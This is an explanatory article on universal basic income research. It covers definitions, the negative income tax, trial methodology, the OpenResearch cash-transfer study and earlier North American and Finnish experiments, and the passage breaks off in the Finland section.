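# Universal basic income research and the role of AI companies in funding it

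## What a basic income is and how a trial measures its effects

A universal basic income (UBI) is a regular cash payment that goes to every member of a population, with no means test and no duty to work. People support the idea for different reasons. Some want to end poverty or replace a complicated set of existing benefits. Others want workers to be freer to turn down bad jobs, and many fear that machines will leave too little paid work to live on. The economists Hoynes and Rothstein (2019) pointed out in *Universal Basic Income in the US and Advanced Countries* that no rich country had ever paid everyone enough to live on without conditions, even as an experiment. There are related payments and many temporary trials, and people often call all of these UBI in public debate.

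### What counts as a basic income

The usual definition of a basic income comes from the Basic Income Earth Network (BIEN), an educational charity, whose *About basic income* lists five features. The payment is made at regular intervals, for example every month. It is paid in cash, so recipients decide what to buy with it. It goes to individuals, not households. It is universal, meaning that everyone gets it. It is also unconditional, so nobody has to pass a means test, hold a job or look for one.

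BIEN leaves the amount open, and people disagree about how large the payment must be. Hoynes and Rothstein reserve the term for a payment large enough to live on. The philosopher Philippe Van Parijs, a prominent advocate, argued in Boston Review (2000) that "basic" only means a floor on which other income can rest, and that a government could start with a floor below subsistence. Whether Alaska already has a UBI depends on which definition is used. The state pays its residents a yearly dividend from a fund built on oil revenue, and in the years before 2019 the payment was between $1,000 and $2,000. Van Parijs counts that as a UBI. Hoynes and Rothstein consider it universal but too small to be a basic income. A neutral name for it is a resource dividend, because residents share the proceeds of something they own in common. The amount depends on those proceeds, not on what residents need.

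Other schemes lack one or more of the five features. A guaranteed income is regular and unconditional, but the Stanford Basic Income Lab's *What is Basic Income?* defines it as going to selected residents, typically those below an income threshold. A one-off grant can go to everybody, but it is not regular. Bruce Ackerman and Anne Alstott, for instance, proposed giving every American $80,000 at age 21. Van Parijs objected that some people would waste the money and then need ordinary welfare. A negative income tax, which Milton Friedman proposed in 1962, pays most to people with no earnings and shrinks at a set rate as they earn more.

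The name of a pilot (a temporary programme that tests what a larger one would do) doesn't reliably show what kind of payment it offers. The IMF (2018) noted that "universal basic income" experiments included short-term payments to selected unemployed people in Finland, 12 years of payments to adults in Kenya, and transfers to randomly chosen households in California. Ontario's basic income pilot offered a single person up to 16,989 Canadian dollars a year and took back 50 cents for each dollar earned, which makes it a negative income tax. A couple could get at most 24,027 dollars, nearly 10,000 less than two single people, so the payment was not individual either, an objection raised in an LSE explainer.

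In the United States, nearly all the recent pilots have been guaranteed income. Corinth and Mayhew (2026), in *What Can We Learn from Guaranteed Basic Income Pilots*, counted 122 of them between 2017 and 2025, leaving out permanent schemes such as Alaska's. Corinth and Mayhew work at the American Enterprise Institute, a centre-right think tank. The pilots paid a total of about $481 million to some 41,000 people, and the average pilot paid $616 a month for a year and a half. Recipients were mostly poor. Across the randomised trials that reported on employment, household income before the payments averaged about $19,000 a year.

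### The same money by two routes

Each person can end up with the same income under a UBI as under a negative income tax, even though only the UBI sends money to the rich.

A UBI and a negative income tax can leave people with the same final income. Under a UBI of $12,000 a year with a flat tax of 25% on all earnings, someone who earns $20,000 pays $5,000 in tax, receives $12,000 and ends with $27,000. Under a negative income tax that guarantees $12,000 and shrinks by 25 cents for every dollar earned, the same person loses $5,000 of the guarantee, receives the other $7,000 and pays no tax, which also leaves $27,000. The break-even point, at which a person neither gains nor loses, is the guarantee divided by the tax rate, or $12,000 ÷ 0.25 = $48,000. The negative income tax charges 25% on earnings above that point. Under both schemes, final income equals $12,000 plus three quarters of earnings.

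| Earnings | UBI received | Tax under the UBI | Negative income tax received | Tax under the negative income tax | Final income, both schemes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $0 | $12,000 | $0 | $12,000 | $0 | $12,000 |
| $20,000 | $12,000 | $5,000 | $7,000 | $0 | $27,000 |
| $48,000 | $12,000 | $12,000 | $0 | $0 | $48,000 |
| $100,000 | $12,000 | $25,000 | $0 | $13,000 | $87,000 |

If these four people were the whole country, the UBI would pay out $48,000 and the negative income tax $19,000. But the UBI would also collect $42,000 in tax, compared with $13,000 under the negative income tax, so both schemes would have a net cost of $6,000.

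In *How to Increase Taxes on the Rich (If You Must)*, the economist Mankiw (2019) describes presenting a similar pair of plans to a group of Harvard undergraduates, with $1,000 a month, a 20% tax and a break-even point of $60,000. More than 90% preferred the means-tested plan. They said it targeted the needy and required less tax, and Mankiw replied that the two plans differ only in framing.

The two schemes are equivalent only in theory, and only when their rates match. Ontario's 50% rate was much steeper. Applied to the $12,000 guarantee, it would leave the person earning $20,000 with $22,000 instead of $27,000. Even with equal rates, the schemes can differ in when people are paid. Van Parijs pointed out that a negative income tax is settled when the tax office examines a year's forms, and people with no money cannot wait that long. They need advance payments, which some will miss through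 ignorance or confusion. People on benefits may also turn down an insecure job because they fear a gap in payments if it ends, whereas a UBI keeps arriving whether they work or not. A tax office that saw earnings every month could remove much of this difference, so the strength of the objection depends on how well the system is administered.

Stigma is harder to remove. People who claim a benefit for the poor reveal to officials, and sometimes to neighbours, that they are poor. Hoynes and Rothstein report that only about half of eligible families took up the main American cash welfare programme that ended in 1996, with stigma among the reasons. Take-up is 80% or more for the Earned Income Tax Credit, a payment to low-paid workers that reaches further up the income scale. They add that nobody knows how much of the difference comes from the credit's wider reach and how much from its link to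 work. A UBI would also reach further up the income scale, but it would not be linked to work.

### How a trial works

Researchers cannot observe the same person over the same years both with and without a payment. The nearest substitute is a randomised trial, in which a lottery assigns people to a treatment group, which gets the payment, or a control group, which does not. Without the lottery, the people who signed up first, or whom officials picked, might already differ from the rest in health or ambition. *Introduction to randomized evaluations*, a guide from J-PAL, a network of economists who run such trials, explains that random assignment removes these systematic differences. Chance differences remain, but they shrink as the groups grow.

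The difference between the two groups' average outcomes estimates the average treatment effect. If 60% of the control group and 58% of the treatment group have jobs after two years, the estimated effect is minus 2 percentage points. This is an average, so some people could have left work because of the payments while others found it. A confidence interval is a range around the estimate that reflects how far chance alone might have moved it. If researchers repeated a trial many times and calculated a 95% interval each time, about 95% of those intervals would contain the true effect.

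The precision of a trial's estimate depends heavily on the trial's size. With 150 people in each group, the interval around that estimate of minus 2 points runs from roughly minus 13 to plus 9, which is consistent with either a large fall or a large rise in employment. With 1,000 people in the treatment group and 2,000 in the control group, it runs from about minus 6 to plus 2. Half of the 30 American trials with employment results that Corinth and Mayhew examined had 151 or fewer people in the treatment group. A finding of "no significant effect" from a trial of that size usually doesn't show that the effect is small.

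Drop-out can bias a trial even when a lottery decides who gets the money. Suppose the payment has no effect, and 60 out of 100 people work in each group. Everyone who gets the money answers the final survey, but 20 of the working people in the control group are too busy to answer. Of the 80 who do answer, 40 have jobs, which is 50%, so the payment seems to have raised employment by 10 percentage points. Average drop-out was 37% in the trials for which Corinth and Mayhew could calculate it, and 55% in the large Los Angeles pilot. A result can still be right after losses that large, but its confidence interval understates the uncertainty because it allows only for chance.

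Most of these pilots also relied on surveys alone. People forget or misreport what they earned, and some evaluators counted unpaid care at home as employment. Misreporting is especially likely under a negative income tax, because a person who hides earnings gets a bigger payment. *Design for "The causal effects of sustained unconditional cash transfers"*, by Bartik, Broockman and colleagues, lists it among several faults in the American trials of the 1970s. Administrative data, such as tax or payroll records, do not depend on people's memory or honesty in surveys, and they cover people who have stopped responding. They can also show effects that appear much later. J-PAL describes an American housing-voucher trial in which adults who moved to less poor neighbourhoods saw no early gain in income or employment, but tax records about twenty years later showed that their children were earning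 more. Because administrative records miss cash-in-hand work and don't show how people spend their time, the better-funded studies combine sources. Vivalt, Rhodes and colleagues, in *The Employment Effects of a Guaranteed Income*, used surveys, administrative records and a phone app.

A last safeguard is preregistration, in which researchers publish their analysis plan in advance. A trial may track dozens of outcomes. If a payment had no effect and researchers tested 20 unrelated outcomes at the usual 5% threshold, the chance of at least one false positive would be 64%. Researchers free to choose afterwards could report only that result. *Pre-Analysis Plan*, by Martin-West, Castro Baker and colleagues (2018), set out the approach for the pilot in Stockton, California, in December 2018, two months before the first payments, though the researchers updated it the following July. Bartik and colleagues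 sorted their trial's employment outcomes into ten families ahead of time and committed to correcting for the number of tests. Preregistration cannot fix a small sample or the loss of participants, but it lets readers compare what researchers planned to measure with what they emphasised.

### Two reasons to work less, and why a pilot tests only one

Labour supply, meaning whether people work for pay and for how many hours, is the outcome that economists argue about most. The income effect is the change in work that comes from having more money while pay for an extra hour stays the same. Theory predicts that this effect reduces work, because people with more money can take more time away from a job. Some advocates expect people to work more, since cash can pay for the childcare or car repair they need to take a job. Only evidence can settle which effect is larger.

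The substitution effect is the change in how much people work that comes from a change in what an hour of work pays. A new 25% tax cuts the pay for a $20 hour to $15, and some people will decide the hour is no longer worth working. A subsidy on earnings has the opposite effect. In 2017, the Earned Income Tax Credit added 40 cents to each dollar earned by a low-paid parent of two, up to a ceiling.

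When a foundation or a city pays for a pilot, recipients get the cash without a tax increase, and the payment does not shrink as they earn more. An extra hour of work still pays what it did before, which is why Corinth and Mayhew describe what these pilots measure as a "pure income effect". A national UBI would need large new taxes, which would add the substitution effect that the pilots leave out.

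A pilot would give the person earning $48,000 an extra $12,000 and leave their pay for extra work unchanged. The national scheme in the example above would leave that person no richer and take a quarter of each extra dollar they earned. For low earners, the extra income and the tax would both encourage less work, and a pilot includes only the extra income, so it probably understates how far they would cut back under a tax-funded scheme. People earning well above the break-even point would be poorer under that scheme, which might lead them to work more, though Hoynes and Rothstein expect this effect to be quite small.

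Trials funded with outside money leave out the taxes a basic income would require, so economists can estimate the effects of those taxes only with a model. In *The Macroeconomic Effects of Universal Basic Income Programs*, Luduvice (2024) simulated replacing American income support with $1,000 a month funded by a consumption tax. The tax had to rise steeply, and employment and output fell. In a second simulation, which held total spending at its existing level, both rose. These results depend on the model's assumptions. A lottery among individuals also can't measure general-equilibrium effects, the changes in prices, wages and jobs that appear only when a policy covers a whole economy, and J-PAL notes that a national policy has a sample size of one.

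AI developers are part of the debate over basic income because they build the technology that many people expect to take over paid work. The Stanford Basic Income Lab says that fear of automation, in the Silicon Valley area and elsewhere, revived interest in basic income in the United States from about 2016. That year Sam Altman, now the head of OpenAI, called for basic income pilots. He later helped fund one of the largest, run by the nonprofit OpenResearch, according to Corinth and Mayhew.

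## The OpenResearch study: $1,000 a month for three years

From November 2020 to October 2023, OpenResearch's trial paid 1,000 people on low incomes in Texas and Illinois $1,000 a month. A control group of 2,000 people got $50 a month. In Onello's *Can Unconditional Cash Transfers Help Reduce Poverty?*, project leader Elizabeth Rhodes says Sam Altman originally wanted ways to mitigate job losses from AI. But the trial did not seek out people who had lost work to machines, and 58% of participants had a job at the start. The payment was a guaranteed income, not a UBI, and usually went to only one person in a household.

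Only a third of the study's 3,000 participants received $1,000 a month, and the rest received less. Some press reports give the impression that everyone received $1,000. Truthout's *Largest Study on Guaranteed Basic Income Proves Transformative for Participants*, for example, states that "Participants received $1,000 a month" and then that the study followed 3,000 participants.

### Recruitment, lotteries and records

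Two nonprofits handed out the money, one in ten counties in and around Dallas and the other in nine counties of northern Illinois, including the Chicago area. Applicants had to be aged 21 to 40, with a 2019 household income of no more than three times the federal poverty level. The nonprofits excluded people who received federal disability benefits or lived in subsidised housing, because the payments might have made them lose that help. Illinois passed a law so that the payments would not count against food stamps, cash welfare or childcare subsidies. Texas protected fewer benefits, and some recipients there may have lost food stamps for a time.

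Most participants (87%) joined after getting a letter that offered "$50 or more" a month, and another 12% came through a phone app for checking food-stamp balances. A first lottery picked 3,000 of the eligible applicants, with quotas to ensure a mix of incomes and ethnic groups. All of them got $50 a month and answered regular surveys while enrolment continued. When enrolment ended in October 2020, a second lottery gave each person a one-in-three chance of getting $1,000 a month instead. Vivalt and colleagues expected drop-out to be highest in the first few months, and waiting let them account for early drop-outs before forming the two groups.

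The participants were 30 years old on average. Two thirds were women, 57% had children at home and a fifth had a bachelor's degree. Their household income averaged about $29,900 before the trial, so the larger payment raised it by about 40%. In most respects they resembled other Americans of the same age and income, though more of them rented their homes.

Interviewers from the University of Michigan reached 97% of participants after about 18 months of payments and 96% after about 30 months. The two groups' response rates differed by 1.7 percentage points in the first of these rounds and 3.2 in the second. Far fewer people dropped out than in the average American pilot. Participants also filled in monthly online surveys and logged their activities in a phone app on two random days a month. The researchers took blood samples to measure health outcomes and used college enrolment data, credit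 files and the payroll records that employers send to state unemployment insurance agencies.

The payroll estimates cover only 1,907 of the 3,000 participants, because some refused consent and the agencies could not match everyone who agreed. Match rates were very similar in the two groups, which makes a serious bias less likely.

The first year of payments came during the pandemic. The researchers had decided in advance to give the 2023 interviews 70% of the weight in their combined estimates and the 2022 interviews 30%, so the employment results mostly describe the period after vaccines became widely available. They published separate analysis plans for employment and health, and they corrected for multiple tests in a way that limits the expected share of false positives among the results they call significant.

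### Recipients worked somewhat less

The table gives the main estimates from the September 2025 version of the employment paper by Vivalt and colleagues. The 95% confidence intervals are calculated from the paper's standard errors, and all income figures exclude the payments.

| Outcome | Control group average | Effect of the payments | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| In work, payroll records and surveys combined | 63% | −3.9 points | −7.2 to −0.6 |
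| In work, surveys only | 74% | −2.2 points | −4.6 to +0.2 |
| In work, payroll records only | 61% | −6.6 points | −10.5 to −2.7 |
| Hours worked per week | 30.3 | −1.4 | −2.6 to −0.1 |
| Weekly hours, participant and partner together | 40.7 | −2.4 | −3.9 to −0.9 |
| Yearly individual income, added up by source | $36,600 | −$1,500 | −$3,300 to +$300 |
| Yearly household income, single question | $48,200 | −$4,200 | −$6,200 to −$2,200 |

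The employment estimate depends a good deal on the data source. Payroll records miss gig work and most self-employment, so recipients who moved into such work would wrongly appear to have stopped working. But the surveys show no such move. Vivalt and colleagues suggest instead that recipients came to value work more highly and so may have been reluctant to tell an interviewer they had no job. The researchers prefer the combined figure.

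The researchers' preferred estimate is that earnings fell by about $1,800 a year. This combines a fall of about $1,600 in wages, measured from payroll records where possible and from surveys otherwise, with a fall of about $200 in income from self-employment, gig work and other sources. The wage estimate has a standard error of $900, so its confidence interval includes zero, and on its own it would be weak evidence. The estimates for household income, employment and hours are firmer, and all show declines.

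These figures have changed since the study first came out. In July 2024, Vivalt and colleagues reported a 2.0-point fall in employment and a $1,500 fall in yearly income. Another version of the abstract put the income loss at about $2,000. By September 2025 the estimates were 3.9 points and $1,800, and in the January 2026 version they were 4.1 points and $1,800. The 2024 figures are close to the survey-only estimates in the later tables, so most of the increase probably comes from greater use of payroll records. The estimated cut in hours has barely changed.

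Recipients' incomes fell only relative to the control group's. Incomes rose in both groups as the economy recovered, but recipients' incomes rose less. The gap widened during the trial, then seemed to narrow near the end, when recipients were searching harder for jobs. After the payments stopped, the gap in payroll records was smaller and no longer statistically significant.

Almost all of the reduction came from fewer people having a job, not from shorter hours in the same job. If 3.9% of people give up a job of 40 hours a week for 50 weeks a year, the average falls by 78 hours a year, or 1.5 hours a week, roughly the drop that the surveys and diaries recorded. In many low-paid jobs, people cannot reduce their hours. At the start of the trial, 44% of those with a job said they would prefer to work more or fewer hours. Recipients' spells out of work also averaged 0.8 months longer than the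 control group's 7.8 months.

Partners cut their hours by about as much as the recipients did. Vivalt and colleagues had not planned this comparison, and the result is not statistically significant after their correction for multiple tests. But household income, a planned outcome, fell by more than the recipients' own income.

The fall in income seems to have been larger among people who started above the poverty line, people without children, and people in Texas. The comparisons by state and by whether people had children were unplanned, and none of the subgroup results is precise enough to rely on heavily.

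### More leisure, but no better jobs

Recipients spent most of the freed time on leisure and some on travel other than commuting. The time diaries rule out even small increases in childcare, exercise, job search or self-improvement.

Recipients and the control group gave nearly the same answers when Vivalt and colleagues asked those in work 35 questions about pay, benefits, security and daily life on the job. The questions tested an argument often made by supporters of cash payments, that people with a financial cushion can hold out for a better job. The confidence interval rules out an improvement of more than 0.022 standard deviations, a tiny amount (a standard deviation measures the typical spread between people). Recipients' hourly pay was 11 cents lower than the control group's, and the data rule out a gain of more than about 60 cents. Recipients were more likely to apply for jobs, but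 they may have sent about 0.8 fewer applications over three months than the control group's average of 5.5. They were no less likely to report barriers to work, such as a lack of transport or childcare.

The payments had no significant effect on education overall. Recipients in their twenties may have studied more, but that estimate is not significant either, and the abstract's wording has become more cautious. The September 2025 version stated that younger participants "may pursue more formal education", while the January 2026 version mentions only that the estimated effects generally appear larger among younger people.

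Recipients reported more business ideas and more willingness to take financial risks. The estimated effect on starting a business was close to zero, although the confidence interval includes increases of up to 2.6 percentage points. The businesses people started were small, including one that printed T-shirts and another that operated a vending machine in an apartment block.

Before publication, the researchers asked economists affiliated with the National Bureau of Economic Research to predict the results, and 43 answered the questions on employment. On average, they slightly underestimated the falls in employment and hours. They were too optimistic about the benefits, expecting hourly pay to rise and college enrolment to increase by 2.5 to 4.4 percentage points. The estimated increase in enrolment in the final year was 0.2 points.

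### How much earnings fell per dollar

The control group received $50 a month, so the treatment group's extra payment was $950 a month, or $11,400 a year. Recipients' own income fell by about $1,800 a year, or about 16 cents for every extra dollar of transfer.

Vivalt and colleagues estimate that household income fell by about $3,300 a year, or 29 cents per dollar ($3,300 ÷ $11,400). The January 2026 version gives 28 cents. Participants' answers to a single question about household income implied a larger fall of $4,200, or 37 cents per dollar. But answers to single questions about their own income had shown larger falls than answers to detailed ones, so the researchers scaled the household figure down to match. That seems reasonable, though there is no direct check because nobody asked for a detailed breakdown of other household members' incomes.

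The $1,800 estimate is very uncertain. If its standard error is about $900, like those of the survey total and the wage estimate, the 95% interval runs from almost nothing to about 31 cents per dollar. At the central estimate of 28 cents, a household kept 72 cents of each extra dollar, or about $8,200 a year.

### Where the money went

Recipients spent more on nearly everything. Bartik, Rhodes and colleagues (2024) estimated in *The Impact of Unconditional Cash Transfers on Consumption and Household Balance Sheets* that monthly spending rose by about $310. The later employment paper gives an estimate of $306, with a 95% interval of roughly $212 to $400. Food and drink accounted for $65 of the increase, rent for $52 and transport for $49, according to OpenResearch. The largest percentage rise was in gifts and loans to family and in charity, which went up by a quarter, or $22 a month. The increase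 in total spending was $290 a month in the first year and $330 in the third.

Spending of $310 and lost household income of $275 (a twelfth of $3,300) account for less than two thirds of the $950. Net saving does not explain the rest, because recipients' net worth did not rise. The researchers think most of the missing money was spending that people forgot to report. Household surveys are known to miss spending, and the main American one captures only about 73% of comparable spending. The true rise in spending was therefore probably well above $310, though correcting for such gaps still leaves about 21 cents of each dollar unexplained.

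OpenResearch's *Key Findings* reports that "Savings increased", and recipients' financial assets did grow by between $1,000 and $2,300 more than the control group's. But their debts grew too, by about $1,800 including mortgages, possibly because more of them took out car loans. Bartik and colleagues estimated that recipients' net worth was about $1,000 lower as a result, although by then they had received $34,200 more than the control group. The estimate is imprecise and a small gain is quite possible, but the data rule out a gain of more than $5,700.

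Credit scores rose by six points, but missed payments and bankruptcies did not change. Recipients kept their spending steadier from month to month. They also rated their financial health higher at first, but the difference had disappeared by the third year. Bartik and colleagues suggest that people may have felt less secure because they knew the payments were about to end.

The lack of saving also affects what the trial can show about permanent payments. Recipients used nearly all the money as it came. In the standard economic model, people spread a windfall over the rest of their lives, and Vivalt and colleagues calculate that a typical 30-year-old would use only about 10% of it in the first three years, whether on goods or on time off. If people treat each month's payment as money for that month, the common objection that they won't change their working lives much for a temporary payment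 is somewhat weaker, although a person might still hesitate to leave a career for a payment that stops in three years.

The payments raised the share of people who changed homes during the trial by 4.1 percentage points, from 43% in the control group. Most recipients who moved stayed in the same area, and those who left did not, on average, move to places with clearly better job markets. The effect on homeownership was small and not statistically significant.

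### Health gains that faded

Advocates had some of their highest hopes for health, since richer Americans live much longer than poorer ones. In *Does Income Affect Health?*, Miller, Rhodes and colleagues (2024) found large improvements in recipients' stress, psychological distress and food security in the first year. By the second year, recipients' mental health no longer differed from the control group's, and by the end of the trial they were no better able to meet their food needs than the control group. Vivalt and colleagues found the same pattern in life satisfaction.

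People may have gotten used to the money, or the extra cash may have been unusually useful in the first year, which was the worst of the pandemic. One trial cannot separate these two explanations. Miller and colleagues warn that the first-year results in particular may not apply to normal times.

The trial found no improvement in physical health. The results rule out gains of more than 0.02 standard deviations in an overall index and 0.01 in an index based on blood tests and similar measures. Estimates for individual measures are less certain. The payments could have reduced the rate of high blood pressure by up to about a quarter without the trial detecting it. Deaths were so rare that the confidence interval for mortality includes a fall of 79%, so we can learn almost nothing from the trial about the effect on mortality. Three years is also a short time to look for health improvements in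 people of about 30.

Recipients spent about $20 a month more on medical care and used hospitals, emergency departments and dentists more. They did not get more vaccines or cancer screenings, and did not report that care had become easier to afford. The extra care might prevent illness later. It might also have led to more diagnoses, which could explain why the share of recipients reporting a health problem or disability that limited their work was 4.3 percentage points higher. That difference was no longer significant by the final interviews.

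In the January 2026 version of their paper, Miller and colleagues reported that children in recipients' households were about 8% more likely to be up to date with their vaccinations, a result that narrowly missed statistical significance after correction for multiple tests. In their newest abstract, they omit this result and report no effect on children's health.

### Children, politics and crime

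Krause, Rhodes and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Unconditional Cash Transfers on Parenting and Children*, found that parents who received the larger payment spent more on their children and supervised them more closely. These parents also reported more developmental difficulties and stress in their children. The researchers think that parents who watched more closely may have noticed more problems. This is hard to distinguish from a real worsening because the findings rely on parents' reports. School records, which do not depend on parents' impressions, showed little change in most outcomes. The poorest parents improved their parenting the most and also used more and better childcare. The payments did not affect how many children people had.

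Political views hardly changed either. *The Causal Effects of Income on Political Attitudes and Behavior* (Broockman, Rhodes and colleagues, 2024) found no effect on political participation and ruled out an effect as large as the turnout gap normally associated with income. The abstract on Miller's *New Research* page also reports some evidence that recipients came to see work as more important, even as a condition for getting government help. This is the opposite of what people would expect if they fear that free cash erodes the work ethic.

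As of June 2026, OpenResearch's *Unconditional Cash Study* documentation page includes no paper on crime, and its only material on housing is short notes from 2024 on moving and homeownership. *The Impacts of Guaranteed Basic Income on Crime Perpetration and Victimization* presents the first experimental results on basic income and crime, which come from Finland.

### The dispute over what the study showed

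Recipients' households in the OpenResearch trial had about $8,200 a year more to live on, even after their lost earnings, and they spent more in every year of the trial. *Guaranteed Income Pilots* (Landry, 2024), a review for the Jain Family Institute, which evaluates such programmes, quoted a headline that "no-strings cash leaves the poor worse off" as one of several contradictory claims about the recent American pilots. For the OpenResearch trial, that claim is wrong on any ordinary measure of living standards. Only the estimate for net worth gives it any support, and that estimate is too imprecise to show a loss.

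A more careful sceptical reading is that the payments caused a moderate fall in work and brought few lasting gains. FEE, a free-market think tank, discussed the employment results and then called the parenting results "similarly underwhelming". It also listed entrepreneurship, community engagement, self-improvement and time with children among the things that UBI supporters "purport to care about". The results support the sceptics on most of these. Recipients worked about 5% less, and they did not spend the time on childcare or retraining or start noticeably more businesses. The early gains in mental health and food security also disappeared, as the sceptics say. However, parents reported supervising their children more closely, and "underwhelming" leaves out the plainest benefit, that people with little money could buy more of what they needed.

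The head of UpTogether, a nonprofit that manages guaranteed income programmes, complained in Fortune (2024) that many reporters had misread the study as showing that the cash makes people "less productive". The objection to that word is fair, because the trial did not measure output per hour and participants' hourly pay hardly changed. The article also conceded that participants "worked slightly fewer hours", which still fits the estimate for hours. But when it was published, the estimated fall in employment was 2.0 percentage points, and that estimate has since doubled.

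On average, the payments did not lead to better jobs, and this is one of the study's most precise results. Some favourable coverage overstated the findings. Ms. Magazine's *The Results of the Biggest Study on Guaranteed Income Programs* said of the recipients, "They took better jobs." Some recipients surely did, as did some people in the control group.

The claim that the money met basic needs has firmer support, since food, rent and transport made up more than half of the measured increase in spending. But higher spending on necessities doesn't prove that fewer people were going without them. Recipients kept spending more on food than the control group even after they were no longer more food secure. They may have bought better food, or the control group's situation may have improved as the pandemic eased.

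The remaining argument is about choice, and the researchers stress different things. In Route Fifty's *Guaranteed income programs might improve people's lives, but not their health* (2024), Sarah Miller advised policymakers who want better health to "start with the policies that are actually about health". Rhodes emphasised that the cash gave people flexibility to meet their own needs and goals. The two statements are compatible, but a claim about flexibility is hard to test because almost anything people did with the money, including working less, would count in its favour.

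Whether the fall in work counts against the programme therefore depends partly on what the payments are for. Vivalt and colleagues argue that recipients' choices showed how highly they value time away from work. That extra leisure is a benefit if the aim is to make poor people better off by their own standards, but if the aim is to help them earn more, the programme failed over these three years. The January 2026 paper also estimates the marginal value of public funds, which is the benefit to recipients for each dollar of net cost to the government. The estimate is close to one, because the fall in earnings would reduce tax revenue only modestly. On that estimate, the payments were not wasted, but they did not pay for themselves through higher earnings. The calculation does not depend on later benefits, which could still appear. The researchers asked participants for permission to follow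 their administrative records for 30 years.

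## Other trials of temporary payments in rich countries

The OpenResearch trial enrolled adults aged 40 or under in two American states, and its first year fell during the pandemic. Its results might not hold for other people or in other years. Researchers have tested temporary payments in rich countries since 1968, and their estimates of the effect on work range from large falls to large rises.

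### The negative income tax experiments

Between 1968 and 1982 the United States government ran four experiments with a negative income tax. They enrolled about 8,700 families in New Jersey and Pennsylvania, in rural Iowa and North Carolina, in Gary, Indiana, and in Seattle and Denver. Economists expected people to work less and wanted to know how much less, according to Moffitt's *The negative income tax* (1981). The average plan guaranteed a family about the poverty line, which was $6,191 a year for a family of four in 1977, and reduced the payment by 50 cents for each dollar earned, so payments stopped once a family of four earned about $12,400. Most plans lasted three years.

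Burtless averaged the results in *The Work Response*. Husbands worked 7% fewer hours than those in the control group, and wives and single mothers worked 17% fewer. The percentages exaggerate the difference between men and women because many wives did little paid work to begin with. Husbands worked 119 fewer hours a year, wives 93 fewer and single mothers 133 fewer. As in the OpenResearch trial, most of the reduction came from people spending longer without a job, not from shorter working weeks.

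The reported loss of earnings was large compared with the payments. Two-parent families in Seattle and Denver received about $2,700 a year more than the control group (in 1985 dollars), and their reported earnings fell by almost $1,800. That is a loss of 67 cents for each extra dollar, compared with 28 cents for households in the OpenResearch trial. But payroll records showed that part of the reported loss came from some families hiding income. In those records, wives' earnings in Seattle and Denver barely fell, and earnings in Gary did not fall at all. Husbands and single mothers in Seattle and Denver hid much less.

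The short length of the plans, by contrast, made the response smaller. In Seattle and Denver, husbands on five-year plans cut their hours by as much as 13%, about twice the fall among husbands on three-year plans. Burtless concluded that the experiments probably understated the response to a generous permanent scheme. Effects may also have outlasted the payments. In *The Long-Term Effects of Cash Assistance*, Price and Song matched participants to Social Security records and found that adults who had received the money earned $1,800 less a year after the experiment ended.

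For decades, reviewers treated the Seattle and Denver results as an outlier and the other effects as small or uncertain. Riddell and Riddell (2025), in *What Did We Learn from the North American Income Maintenance Experiments*, reanalyzed the data on two-parent families and disagreed. They set aside Gary and Seattle because the treatment and control groups there differed before the payments began. In Seattle, every control family joined in December 1970, while half of the treatment group joined between August and October 1971, after layoffs at Boeing had pushed local unemployment to 14%. In New Jersey, the original analysts had used only about half of the families. With the full sample, wives' hours fell by 36%, though husbands' hours did not change significantly. In Denver, wives' hours fell by 21% and husbands' by 10%.

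These new estimates fix the problems with the samples but still depend on what families told interviewers, so they may include some hidden earnings.

### Canada's two attempts

Canada's federal government and the province of Manitoba ran a similar experiment, Mincome, from 1974 to 1978. For a family of four, the guaranteed income was initially 3,800 to 5,800 Canadian dollars a year. The governments ended it without paying for any analysis, and most of the records stayed on paper. Advocates have often quoted a later estimate that working hours fell by only 1% for men and 3% for married women. Riddell and Riddell could not reproduce the study behind it. They digitised the missing records for Winnipeg, which gave them a sample of 821 couples, and found that hours fell by 8% for husbands and 26% for wives.

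The same records suggest that families benefited from the time. In the control group, 57% of wives were satisfied with their husband's help around the house, and the payments raised that share by about 15 percentage points. Wives' satisfaction with their marriage rose by 12 points.

Ontario's pilot, which began in 2017, ended before it could produce results like these. About 4,000 people had signed up for three years of payments, but a newly elected provincial government cancelled the pilot in 2018 and stopped the payments in March 2019. Recipients lost income they had planned around, and researchers couldn't complete the follow-up needed to measure the pilot's effects. Any pilot that needs public money for longer than an election cycle risks being cancelled in the same way.

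### The divorce finding

The first results on marriage from Seattle and Denver appeared in 1977 and seemed to show that the payments had roughly doubled the number of break-ups. The final report put the increase at 40 to 60%. In 1978, opponents of President Carter's welfare reform cited the finding in Congress, and it helped turn senators against a guaranteed income.

Most people had expected the opposite, because ordinary welfare went mainly to single mothers and extending help to couples should have given them a reason to stay together. With no other income, a mother of two who left her husband could get about $3,200 a year from welfare. The least generous experimental plans guaranteed a couple $3,800 if they stayed together and the mother $3,200 if she left, which favoured staying. The most generous plans guaranteed the couple $5,600 and the mother $4,600 if she left, so they made both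 marriage and separation easier to afford.

Cain and Wissoker (1988), in *Do income maintenance programs break up marriages*, found a much weaker effect when they used all the years of data and separated the payments from a job-training programme offered to many of the same couples. Couples offered only the cash broke up about 14% more often than control couples, and the difference was not statistically significant. Riddell and Riddell then looked at each city and found that the payments appeared to raise the chance of a break-up by 7 percentage points in Seattle, but by a statistically insignificant 1.5 points in Denver and by almost nothing in Winnipeg. Because random assignment seems to have failed in Seattle, the original finding is probably wrong, though a small effect on marriage remains possible.

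### Finland, Germany and Ireland

In 2017 and 2018, Finland paid 2,000 unemployed people €560 a month in place of a minimum unemployment benefit of the same size, so those who stayed unemployed had about the same income as before. They no longer had to look for work, and they kept the payment if they found a job. Participation was compulsory, and the control group was the roughly 173,000 other people on the same benefits. The researchers used employment records, so drop-out was not a problem.

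The change made work pay much better. Verho, Hämäläinen and Kanninen (2022) calculated in *Removing Welfare Traps* that the share of a full-time wage lost to taxes and withdrawn benefits fell by 23 percentage points. But in the first year, the difference in days worked between recipients and the control group was not statistically significant. Recipients worked about six days more in the second year, but by then the government had tightened the rules for other unemployed people, so the cause is unclear. According to VATT's *The Finnish basic income experiment*, no realistic national policy could improve incentives as much as this trial did. The results fit poorly with the view that benefit rules are the main cause of unemployment, and with the view that unemployed people will stop looking for work once nobody makes them. Recipients also reported better well-being, but fewer than a third of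 them answered the survey.

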